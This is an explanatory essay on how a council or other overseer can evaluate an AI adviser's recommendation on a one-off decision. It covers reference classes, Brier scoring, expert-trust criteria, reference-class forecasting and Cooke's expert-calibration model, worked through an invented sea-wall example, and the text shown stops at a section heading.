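# Judging AI recommendations on one-of-a-kind cases with no reference class

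## Why a one-off recommendation is hard to test

AI models now produce strategic options as well as factual answers. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) gives the examples of a founder asking which venture to pursue and a laboratory asking which line of research to pursue next quarter. The overseer, the person or body that must accept, change or reject the advice, usually judges an adviser by results. Anyone who records a weather forecaster's predictions and the results each day can tell after a year whether the forecaster is good. An overseer can't build such a record for a one-off case, which is a decision that someone makes once and for which no agreed set of similar past cases exists. It may never become clear whether the advice was right.

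Overseers can still ask the adviser test questions, compare it with other advisers, review its reasoning, or carry out the decision in stages so that they can stop partway. How much these methods can establish about a single recommendation depends on what evidence is missing.

### A sea wall or a buyout

In an invented example, a coastal city has a low-lying district of 3,000 homes that floods more often every decade. The council will vote once on whether to build a sea wall or buy the homes and move the residents to higher ground. It asks an AI adviser, which recommends the buyout and gives an 80% probability that it would cost the city less over fifty years than the wall, counting construction, compensation and flood damage.

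The city's staff would like to know how often advice like this has worked. To find out, they need a reference class, which is a set of past cases whose outcomes can help predict this one. They could count buyouts of flooded districts, coastal works in cities of this size, or every large public project of the last forty years. The success rate will differ between these sets, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which set is right. Babichenko (2026) describes the same problem with judging governments in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*. A country can be compared with its neighbours or with its own past, but people can dispute which neighbour or period is most comparable.

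If the council follows the advice, in fifty years the city will know roughly what the buyout cost. But because the wall won't have been built, however long the city waits, it can't find out what the wall would have cost or how many storms would have come over it.

Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem "selective labels". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines this as a setting where an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed, so the observed outcomes come from a non-random part of the population. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines a hard case from medicine, predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded recovery outcome. For the uncertain patients, the study uses experts' guesses about what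 would have happened. Doctors at least have other patients whose outcomes they did see. Feedback can be even scarcer elsewhere, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that in many fields where AI systems give advice, feedback on the quality of decisions comes very late or not at all.

Even a long series of decisions may not be enough to test an adviser's recommendations, as Babichenko shows with a small model. In every round, a decision-maker chooses between a safe option worth 2 and a risky option worth either 1 or 3, and an adviser recommends one of them. An outside observer sees the choice, the advice, and the payoff of the chosen option. In a third of the rounds, both parties favour the safe option. In another third, both favour the risky one, which pays 3 four times out of five. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends the risky option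 and the decision-maker takes the safe one.

Two quite different situations produce exactly this record. Perhaps the adviser knows more. Then, in the rounds of disagreement, the risky option had an 80% chance of paying 3, its expected value was 2.6, and the decision-maker was wrong to pass it up. Or perhaps the decision-maker knows more, the chance was only 40%, the expected value was 1.8, and passing it up was correct. Nobody ever sees the payoff of the rejected option, so even an endless series of rounds leaves the observer unable to tell which party is better informed. (The result assumes that both parties simply back whatever they think best and do not play to the observer.)

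The council is worse off than this observer, since it gets one round.

### Ground truth, calibration and the Brier score

Ground truth is the fact that would settle whether an answer or a recommendation was right. Next year's readings from the harbour gauge will show whether the water passes three metres. The ground truth for whether the buyout is better than the wall is a comparison between two futures, and the city will see only one of them.

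Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, considers two substitutes an overseer might use. The first is a key of correct choices, which records what an informed judge would have picked in each case. Helzner could not credibly build such a key for a study of insurance claims, because asking specialists is expensive and they disagree, so the key depends on which of them one asks. The second is a key of outcomes, which measures the wrong thing because a sound decision can turn out badly through luck. People who know that a decision ended badly also tend to think worse of the decision itself, which is called outcome bias. If a once-in-a-thousand-years storm hits the new district in its second year, the buyout will look foolish regardless of its merits at the time of the vote.

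When the outcomes do become known, there are standard ways to score an adviser that gives probabilities. One is calibration, which measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an adviser gives 80% to each of ten events and eight happen, its forecasts match the frequency exactly.

The Brier score measures the size of the errors by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example just given, each of the eight events that happened contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the two that did not contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. An adviser that said 50% every time would score 0.25, and one that claimed certainty every time would score 0.20, with eight zeros and two ones. An adviser gets its best expected score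 by stating the probability it believes.

An adviser can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that 30% of projects fail, and gives 30% for every project, is well calibrated but cannot tell which projects are more likely to fail. Evaluators therefore often compare a forecaster's Brier score with the score of a constant forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026) made this comparison in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, using 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for the constant forecast. The models had no web search and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to how well AI forecasts today. The results are more useful as evidence of how much data the measure needs, because more than 1,100 shared questions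 were too few to distinguish the 0.004 difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 from no difference.

The council's adviser made one forecast, of 80%. If anyone could score it, its Brier score would be either 0.04 or 0.64, depending on the outcome. Neither score would be much evidence of calibration, which is a property of many forecasts.

### What one result is worth

If the council could somehow learn whether its adviser had been right, despite the missing comparison, how much would that tell it?

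Suppose a good adviser is right in 80% of such cases and a poor one in 60%, and the council initially thinks its adviser is equally likely to be either. If the advice proves right half a century later, the probability that the adviser is good rises only from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. A failure would be more informative, because poor advisers fail twice as often as good ones, but it would still leave a one-in-three chance that the adviser was good.

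Each success multiplies the odds by 4/3, so it takes eleven successes in a row to get past 95%. Even a good adviser manages such a run less than 9% of the time.

A more realistic plan allows for some failures and sets acceptable error rates in advance. If the overseer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a poor adviser and an 80% chance of passing a good one, the test needs about 33 cases, with a pass mark of 25 correct. Distinguishing an adviser who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, with the same error limits, takes about 119 cases. The cases also have to be independent. If 33 recommendations all rest on the same sea-level projection, they will tend to fail together, so they provide far less information than 33 independent ones.

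Real evaluations of strategic advice often fall short of this. Manchuliantsau tested a scoring system for business strategies on start-ups from 2012 to 2014 whose outcomes were known, with 21 usable cases, 6 of them successes. The system had an estimated 0.756 chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.471 to 0.980, so the test could not rule out chance. Manchuliantsau also warns against confusing three questions: whether an adviser ranks the options well, whether its probabilities are calibrated, and whether anyone does better by acting on its advice. The council cares most about the third, which the pilot did not measure.

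### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

People had to choose between advisers they could not check long before AI existed. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He lists five places to look for such a reason: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

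People disagree about whether an AI model counts as an expert, but the council can use Goldman's list without settling that question. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison with human experts is only meant to establish that AI can be a source of authority and trust. That is enough for the council to use the list.

Goldman thinks that track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge today's answer could not have judged yesterday's when it was given, but Goldman argues that claims become easier to check with time. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some knowledge that the rest of us lack.

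This works for eclipses and for repairs, but Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* how quickly it stops working. If your new brake pads perform well, you have evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but hardly any that the old ones needed replacing. The buyout has the same problem. A dry and prosperous new district would show that the city can move people competently, but not whether a wall would have worked. Sometimes experts cannot even agree on what counts as success, as when economists and epidemiologists disagreed over COVID lockdowns.

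A strong record elsewhere gives some reason to defer. If an adviser is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing your own opinion into its answers may only make them worse. Lange (2025) makes this argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, but says the user should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the field where the system has proved itself, when the system shows recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. An adviser whose record consists of flood forecasts is outside its proven field when it weighs the break-up of a neighbourhood against the cost of concrete.

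The other four kinds of evidence are available before the vote, and each has its own weakness.

A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises. Goldman suggests watching two experts debate instead. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He adds that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more. Levy goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who lacks debating skill. Language models write fluently about nearly everything, so their fluency is even weaker evidence of knowledge.

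In Goldman's analysis, a second adviser's agreement is evidence for the first adviser's view only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. If a second model endorses the buyout 90% of the time whether the first model's advice is good or bad, its endorsement multiplies the odds that the advice is good by 0.9 / 0.9, which is 1, and the council learns nothing. If it endorses good advice 90% of the time and bad advice 45% of the time, its endorsement doubles the odds. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle behind this argument and the assumption on which Goldman's proof relies. The practical worry remains, and it also applies to agreement between AI and people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) notes that, without ground truth, close agreement with experts may only reflect biases that the models and experts share.

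Levy points out that third-party appraisal leaves the novice with a similar problem, because they must now decide which appraisers to trust. For AI, there may be few to choose from. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) asserts that no credible, independent infrastructure exists for finding out how well AI systems perform on the highest-stakes topics. The paper also proposes such a system, so this claim may be overstated.

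An adviser's interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The council can ask who built its adviser and whether that firm also sells relocation services. A conflict of interest would be a reason for suspicion, but ruling one out would not show that the adviser is competent.

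On Goldman's account, the softer kinds of evidence ultimately depend on track records, which is a further problem, especially for one-off cases. Novices verify a few experts by their results, and those experts then train and vouch for others, so trust in the others still depends on cases that somebody could check. If a whole class of decisions never yields a checkable result, an endorsement from within that class has little to support it.

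In Babichenko's model, an adviser can give a recommendation and also forecast the results of whichever option the decision-maker takes. Those forecasts can be checked, and over many rounds, scoring them by squared error identifies the better-informed party. The council could ask for similar forecasts. If it votes for the buyout, its adviser could predict now what share of owners will accept the first offer within two years and what the average home will cost the city. These forecasts would begin to test the adviser's knowledge of buyouts in two years instead of fifty. The council still wouldn't know what the wall would have cost.

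## Finding comparable cases for a case that seems unique

The city's staff still have to decide which of their candidate reference classes to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have argued about it since the 1860s. People who forecast the cost of bridges and railways face it whenever they look for comparable projects, but they have developed a working method anyway.

### The reference class problem

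*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the reference class problem as a situation in which a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the event in question is more common in one class than in the other. If one class contained the other, a reviewer could follow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and use the narrowest class with reliable data. When the two classes merely overlap, the narrowest class is the overlap, which may contain only the case at hand.

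Their illustration is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten of the spectators are boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. (With these exact numbers a careful reader can work out the answer. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Real records seldom overlap so helpfully.)

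The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other theories of probability too, not just the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. The classical theory counts equally possible cases, so someone has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. If probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, someone has to decide which evidence to include. If it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, the probability depends on how one describes the set-up.

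Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. The loosest version asks only that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability. This avoids the reference class problem, but it would let the council's adviser say 5% or 95% about the buyout with equal justification. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why anyone should act on the number. A stricter subjectivist can require beliefs to follow observed frequencies, but then has to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which objective considerations should shape it.

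Hájek splits the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is whether the buyout has one true probability of costing less than the wall. He thinks this problem goes away if we treat every probability as conditional on something. The buyout then has one probability given that it is a buyout and another given that it is a large public project. These don't conflict, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities the council should act on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

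Using an AI model still leaves the question of which past cases are comparable. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a statistical model amounts to automatically grouping similar cases, and that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same individual. The adviser's 80% estimate may depend on a grouping that nobody has written down.

### Many predictions are easier to settle than one

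Roth and Tolbert show that this kind of disagreement shrinks when models make predictions about many people. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict each patient's chance of being readmitted within twelve weeks. Both match the records for every group anyone has checked, yet they disagree about thousands of patients. The hospital can take all the patients for whom the first model's probability is clearly lower and count how many came back. If the first model's average for this group is 30% and the second's is 50%, at least one average must be off by ten points or more.

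The hospital can then correct whichever model failed and look for the next group on which the two disagree. Each correction lowers a model's Brier score, which can't go below zero, so the process has to stop, and by then the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that models starting with a Brier score of 0.1 or better need on the order of 34,000 cases to agree within five percentage points on 95% of people.

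The council doesn't have thousands of districts, so two models that disagree about whether the buyout is better than the wall could keep disagreeing. Roth and Tolbert say their method cannot settle a single case. The method could help with smaller predictions within the buyout, such as which of the 3,000 owners will accept an offer. By the same formula, agreement within ten points on 90% of owners would take about 3,000 records. The district has only that many homes, so the records would have to come from earlier buyouts elsewhere.

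### The case that few decisions are unique

The council might decide that its choice is unlike any other. Researchers who study judgement think people reach that conclusion too easily. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein propose treating a singular decision, such as a president's response to an epidemic, as a recurrent decision that happens only once. They argue that the same errors of judgement occur whether or not a decision will come up again, so procedures that improve repeated decisions should improve singular ones too. Their argument is about how to decide, and it doesn't supply a set of past outcomes.

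Kahneman learned how easily people overlook such outcomes when he joined a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, a story retold in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). The members' estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The first estimates took what Kahneman called the inside view, based on the details of the project itself, while the expert's recollection was an outside view, based on what had happened to similar projects.

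Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects overrun, blames part of this on "uniqueness bias", the tendency of planners to see their projects as more singular than they are. To test the idea, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, approached 365 organisations. Of these, 34 shared written records of the planned and actual performance of 1,365 finished IT projects. The researchers interviewed the leaders of 219 of the projects and asked how far they agreed, from one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness Trap*, a companion article for managers, open with the figure of more than 1,300 projects, but this is the same study.)

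Cost data existed for 167 of the 219 projects. Each extra point on the uniqueness scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7), or about 45 points between the bottom and top of the scale. The researchers estimated the risk of an extreme overrun, defined as 76% or more, at 1% for projects rated one and 37% for projects rated ten. The 37% is a prediction from a fitted curve, although the companion article presents it as a share of actual projects. The coefficients printed in the paper give a figure nearer 30%. Perceived uniqueness had no significant association with delays or benefit shortfalls, for which there was less data.

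To check whether the highly rated projects really were unique, the researchers then compared the 59 rated seven or more with 6,219 others. They found an earlier, similar project for every one in the same organisation or industry. Five were bank projects to comply with new regulations, and other banks in the same country were carrying out the same kind of project. One manager had given his project a ten because nobody had installed that software in the Czech Republic before, but his own company was already running it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

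A precedent is weaker than a reference class, however. One earlier project of similar scope refutes the claim that nothing like this has ever happened, but it gives almost no idea of the range of outcomes. The researchers also conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, but the check can't establish this because it found no unique projects and left out projects with low ratings.

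### Whether believing a project unique makes it fail

*The Uniqueness Trap* calls uniqueness bias the cause of the overruns. The working paper is rightly more cautious. The interviews took place after the projects had finished, so a manager whose budget had doubled may have decided in hindsight that the project was one of a kind. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out statistically, though they still think the evidence favours their reading. They suggest a study that follows projects over time, which could record the ratings before anyone knows how a project will end.

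Another possibility is that hard projects both feel unique and cost more. Projects with complex processing, shifting requirements and many unknowns in the design were rated as more unique. According to the paper, none of these features helped explain extreme overruns once the analysis included perceived uniqueness. But only about 27 projects had an extreme overrun, too few to separate such closely related causes. In one model in the paper's appendix, both unknowns in the design and perceived uniqueness predicted extreme overruns.

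The study is weak evidence that talking managers out of believing their case is unique would save money, but better evidence that an overseer who hears "this has never been done before" should have someone look for comparable cases. The search takes little effort, and it succeeded all 59 times in this sample.

### Forecasting from a reference class, step by step

Once the staff have found comparable projects, they can use reference-class forecasting, which predicts a case from the distribution of outcomes in its class. Flyvbjerg sets out three steps:

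1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Build the distribution of outcomes, for example by listing how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected data on 172 finished road projects and found that 80% of them had overrun by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds an "uplift" of 32% to the estimate, while one who will accept a 50% chance adds 15%.

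The first recorded use came that October, when a consultancy reviewed plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The reviewers applied the rail uplift of 57% to the same base and got £400 million.

Suppose the engineers estimate that the sea wall will cost $600 million. The British tables have no entry for sea walls, so the staff use the one for bridges and tunnels, which are also large structures that often stand in water. The uplift is 23% for a 50% chance of staying within budget, which gives $738 million, and 55% for an 80% chance, which gives $930 million. Flyvbjerg recommends the higher level of certainty for a stand-alone project with no other funds to draw on, like this one. He would allow a smaller uplift only if the engineers had evidence that they estimate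 costs better than the people behind the earlier projects did.

Suppose also that the staff estimate the buyout at $750 million, or $250,000 a home. The wall is $150 million cheaper on the raw estimates, but $180 million more expensive with the 80% uplift. Buyouts can overrun too, and adjusting only the wall's estimate tilts the comparison against the wall, so the buyout needs its own reference class.

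### When no class fits the whole case

If a project has no direct precedent, *The Uniqueness Trap* advises managers to break it into parts that do. A project leader at an international bank told the researchers that big change programmes there often looked unique until someone took them apart. A team planning to move data to a new system could then ask people who had done other moves. (Researchers on AI oversight also split up tasks, but mainly to make each piece small enough for a person to judge.)

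Most of the district move splits easily into parts that have comparable cases. Recent sales of similar homes help estimate purchase prices, and earlier voluntary buyouts help estimate the share of owners who will accept a first offer. Demolition contracts are comparable cases for clearing the old site, and housing programmes and road schemes are comparable cases for the construction on higher ground.

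Adding up the budgets for the parts can overstate what the whole project needs. Suppose two parts each have an expected cost of $100 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, with costs that follow a bell curve. Each needs about $117 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget, or $234 million in total. If the parts are independent, $224 million is enough for the same 80% chance overall, because an overrun on one will sometimes coincide with a saving on the other. If a building boom raises both costs at once, the council needs close to the full $234 million.

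Splitting also loses one of the main advantages of the outside view. The final cost of a whole past project includes everything that went wrong, foreseen or not, while a list of parts covers only what the planner thought to include. The list also misses problems that arise between parts, such as residents selling their old homes before the new ones are ready. The staff should therefore keep at least one class of whole projects as a check, even if it fits badly.

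Staff can also keep whole cases but give more weight to those most like the present one. Suppose they find four earlier moves of flood-prone neighbourhoods, with cost overruns of 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%. The plain average is 40%. If the cases run from most to least similar and the staff weight them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average falls to 27%. With the weights reversed, it rises to 53%. Four cases are very few, and the result depends heavily on similarity judgements that someone has to defend. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which similarity weighting gave better forecasts than regression models, but they caution that studies have tested the newer versions of the method on few projects.

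A civil servant in Sweden found a third way to manage without a reference class. He needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its reactors, when almost no country had carried out a planned decommissioning. Flyvbjerg said he had no data and couldn't help. But the official noticed that his consultants' report gave reactors a lower cost risk than ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense for work that would take decades and hardly anyone had done. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and correcting the payments as experience accumulated, and this became national policy.

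If everyone agrees that moving 3,000 households is at least as risky as building a road, the council can apply the same idea and use the road figures as the minimum uplift for the buyout. Roads overran by 20.4% on average, so the buyout's expected cost rises from $750 million to at least $903 million. The budget for an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun rises to at least $990 million. This is more than the $930 million for the wall, so the wall is cheaper to carry out once both estimates have an uplift.

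None of these techniques covers what happens to the neighbourhood itself. A few whole communities have moved before, but they differ in size, wealth and reason for leaving, and records of how their residents fared afterwards don't show how they would have fared had they stayed. The council has no reference class for forecasting whether people will keep their friends, jobs and schools over the next thirty years. Forecasting also can't settle how much those things should count against the cost.

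### The evidence for the method, and its critics

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of reference-class forecasting published between 2001 and 2025. Most of the comparisons favour the method. Among 420 public building projects in Turkey, for instance, it improved on the conventional cost estimates. It did best before the design was complete, and other statistical methods outperformed it once detailed plans existed. The method therefore suits a council that has to vote before detailed design begins.

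The results are less consistent elsewhere. The method did not improve the estimates for one Danish megaproject. In Iceland, the road authority's own forecasts were already good enough that a researcher saw no urgent need to switch. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A more accurate cost forecast can therefore lead to a worse decision if the overseer raises the estimated costs without adjusting the estimated benefits.

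The accuracy of reference-class forecasting depends on which past projects are in the class. In one comparison, the method beat the alternatives only when the past projects were sufficiently similar to the new one. A study of 52 projects found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. The method is also meant to take human judgement out of forecasting, but there is a large gap in the research on how much forecasts would vary if different managers each chose the class for the same project. Cantarelli and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

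Critics led by the engineering researcher Peter Love dispute the theory behind the method. They think overruns come mostly from complexity, uncertainty and honest error, and that estimators can be pessimistic as well as optimistic. They add that past data can measure known risks but cannot account for true uncertainty. In 2018 Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied to an earlier version of this criticism. They argued that bias is the root cause of overruns, that extreme overruns are far more common than a bell curve would predict, and that conventional estimates have been wrong in the same direction for a century. They also accused their opponents of bad practice with data. Cantarelli, one of the thirteen, has since written in a review with her colleagues that the science on this question is "far from settled".

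The cause of past overruns matters less for the wall's budget than either side suggests. If one bridge or tunnel in five overran by more than 55%, that is a reason to expect an overrun whether the planners were biased or unlucky, as long as the same causes still apply. On uncertainty, Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the outcomes of past projects already include the effects of surprises, but this is true only of the kinds of surprise that have happened before. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and the sea level in fifty years could be one.

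Love and others also warn of manipulation. A promoter who wants a final figure of $600 million and knows that the city will add 55% to any estimate can submit $387 million. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, accepts that people can game any method, and wants the method combined with better incentives and independent reviews. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team produce the estimate and another apply the uplift. They conclude that most current criticism concerns how people use the method rather than its core logic.

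### Checking an AI's choice of class

An overseer can start from Flyvbjerg's procedure for reviewing someone else's forecast. The reviewer sets up an independent benchmark from past projects, compares the forecast with it, checks the forecaster's record, looks for further risks and asks the forecaster to comment before reaching a conclusion. An AI adviser that can name one reference class can also name others, so the overseer can use several benchmarks instead of one.

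The council would first ask the adviser which past cases its 80% depends on. It would then ask for the strongest rival reference classes, including one that a supporter of the wall would choose, and the forecast based on each. The table shows the results for the wall's $600 million estimate, using cost overruns reported by Flyvbjerg and by Cantarelli and colleagues.

| Class for the wall | Average overrun | Expected cost | Budget for an 80% chance |
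|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | $722 million | $792 million |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | $803 million | $930 million |
| Rail | 44.7% | $868 million | $942 million |
| Dams | 96% | $1,176 million | no figure |

The expected cost of the buyout was at least $903 million. The wall is cheaper to build than that if the reference class is roads, bridges or rail, so the choice among those three hardly matters. Only the dam class could make the buyout cheaper. The staff can now ask the engineers whether building this wall is more like building a bridge or a dam, which is a much narrower question than whether the project is unique. They can also go back to the adviser, which recommended the buyout. Either it treated the wall as something like a dam, or its answer depends on flood damage and upkeep over the fifty years. The council should find out which, because the evidence for the two would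 be quite different.

The comparison only helps if the classes are real alternatives. A model that has already recommended the buyout may choose classes that support it, so it is safer to ask in a new session, describing the district but not the recommendation. Repeating the request several times would serve as a small noise audit, which measures how much judgements of the same case vary. At least one class should come from a person. The council should also ask for the names of the projects in each class and look some of them up, since language models sometimes invent sources and the same few projects can appear in several classes.

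If the answer changes with the class, the council shouldn't count the classes as votes. Three out of four classes supporting the wall doesn't imply a 75% probability, because the adviser could have changed that proportion by listing ten kinds of road.

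## Scoring an adviser on questions with known answers

Both of the council's options depend on how far the sea will rise at the harbour over the next fifty years, which nobody can look up. But the staff can ask the adviser similar questions whose answers they can check, such as what the average water level at the harbour gauge will be next year. Analysts have tested human experts this way since the late 1980s, on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes, and researchers have recently applied the same tools to AI models.

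### Asking for a range

Structured expert elicitation means obtaining probabilities from experts by a documented procedure. Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for an unknown quantity. Suppose the adviser gives 20, 35 and 60 centimetres for the rise at the harbour. It is putting a 5% chance on a rise below 20 centimetres, a 50% chance on one below 35 and a 95% chance on one below 60, which leaves a 90% chance that the rise is between 20 and 60. Engineers need that range to decide how much spare height to give a wall.

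Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say the ideal question is about something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to people. They also warn that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The method is therefore better suited to predicting the sea level than the future of the neighbourhood.

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA are procedures for collecting judgments from a group of experts, and none of them requires a test of whether the experts judge well. In a Delphi study, as *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, experts read the same briefing and separately write down estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise, and the rounds continue until the answers settle, which typically takes three or four months. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation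 Framework, experts first judge alone and then meet to agree on one distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after hearing the discussion. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts also start alone and then talk, but they revise in private and the facilitator averages the results.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed such a test in 1988. In Cooke's classical model, experts answer both the target questions and seed questions from their own field. The analyst already knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them.

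Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seeds that are predictions on the same subject as the target, with answers due shortly after the session. Past facts from a neighbouring subject are their last resort. They recommend at least 15 seeds, up from the eight to ten in earlier guidance, in the same format as the target questions. General-knowledge questions make poor seeds. According to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and scores on these questions don't predict how well experts do in their own field.

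Three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions. To test this, the analyst computes the relative entropy, the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals, and multiplies it by 2N. Here s is the share of true answers in an interval, p is the share expected there, and N is the number of seeds. For an accurate expert with many independent seeds, the result follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that an accurate expert would get a result at least this large by chance.

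Suppose the council's adviser answers ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 3, 2, 3 and 2 across the intervals, where an accurate adviser would expect 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. The relative entropy is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.531.

Multiplying by 20 gives 10.62, and the p-value is about 0.014. The adviser's ranges are too narrow, because five answers in ten fell outside them when about one should have.

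The score of 0.014 is only approximate, because Hanea and Nane show that with ten seed questions the statistic is still far from a chi-square distribution. A simpler test, which counts answers outside the 90% range, gives 0.002 for five out of ten. The score also depends on the number of questions. If the adviser answered twenty and missed in the same proportions, its score would fall to about 0.0001, so comparisons are fair only between advisers who have answered the same number.

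An adviser could pass on calibration by giving enormous ranges. If all ten answers fall inside them, five on each side of the median, the calibration score is 0.55. The information score rewards narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's percentiles divide this extended interval into four parts. The expert's score on the question is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four parts, where p is the probability the expert gives to a part and r is the fraction of the extended interval's length it takes up. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions. On a question about a percentage, with 0 to 100 as the extended interval, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 give an information score of 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 give about 1.15.

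An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The table adds two invented human experts to the council's panel and uses a cutoff of 0.05.

| | True answers per interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight, no cutoff | Weight with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 3% | 0% |
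| Oceanographer | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% | 52% |
| Coastal engineer | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 47% | 48% |

The adviser gives the narrowest ranges but receives almost no weight. Calibration scores vary between experts by many orders of magnitude, while information scores vary by a factor of about three, so narrow ranges can't make up for inaccuracy.

In practice, software chooses the cutoff. It tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, scores the resulting combination on the seeds as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product. Like the Brier score, this scoring rewards honest answers, provided it uses a cutoff and the series of questions is long enough.

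The weights apply to the experts' whole distributions. Averaging the percentiles instead is a common mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between calibration scores above 0.05. They construct two experts who give identical 90% ranges, yet one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. The only difference is that four of the second expert's medians exactly match the true answer, and the formula counts those answers as falling below the median. Even so, the first expert would get about twice the weight.

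### How well experts do

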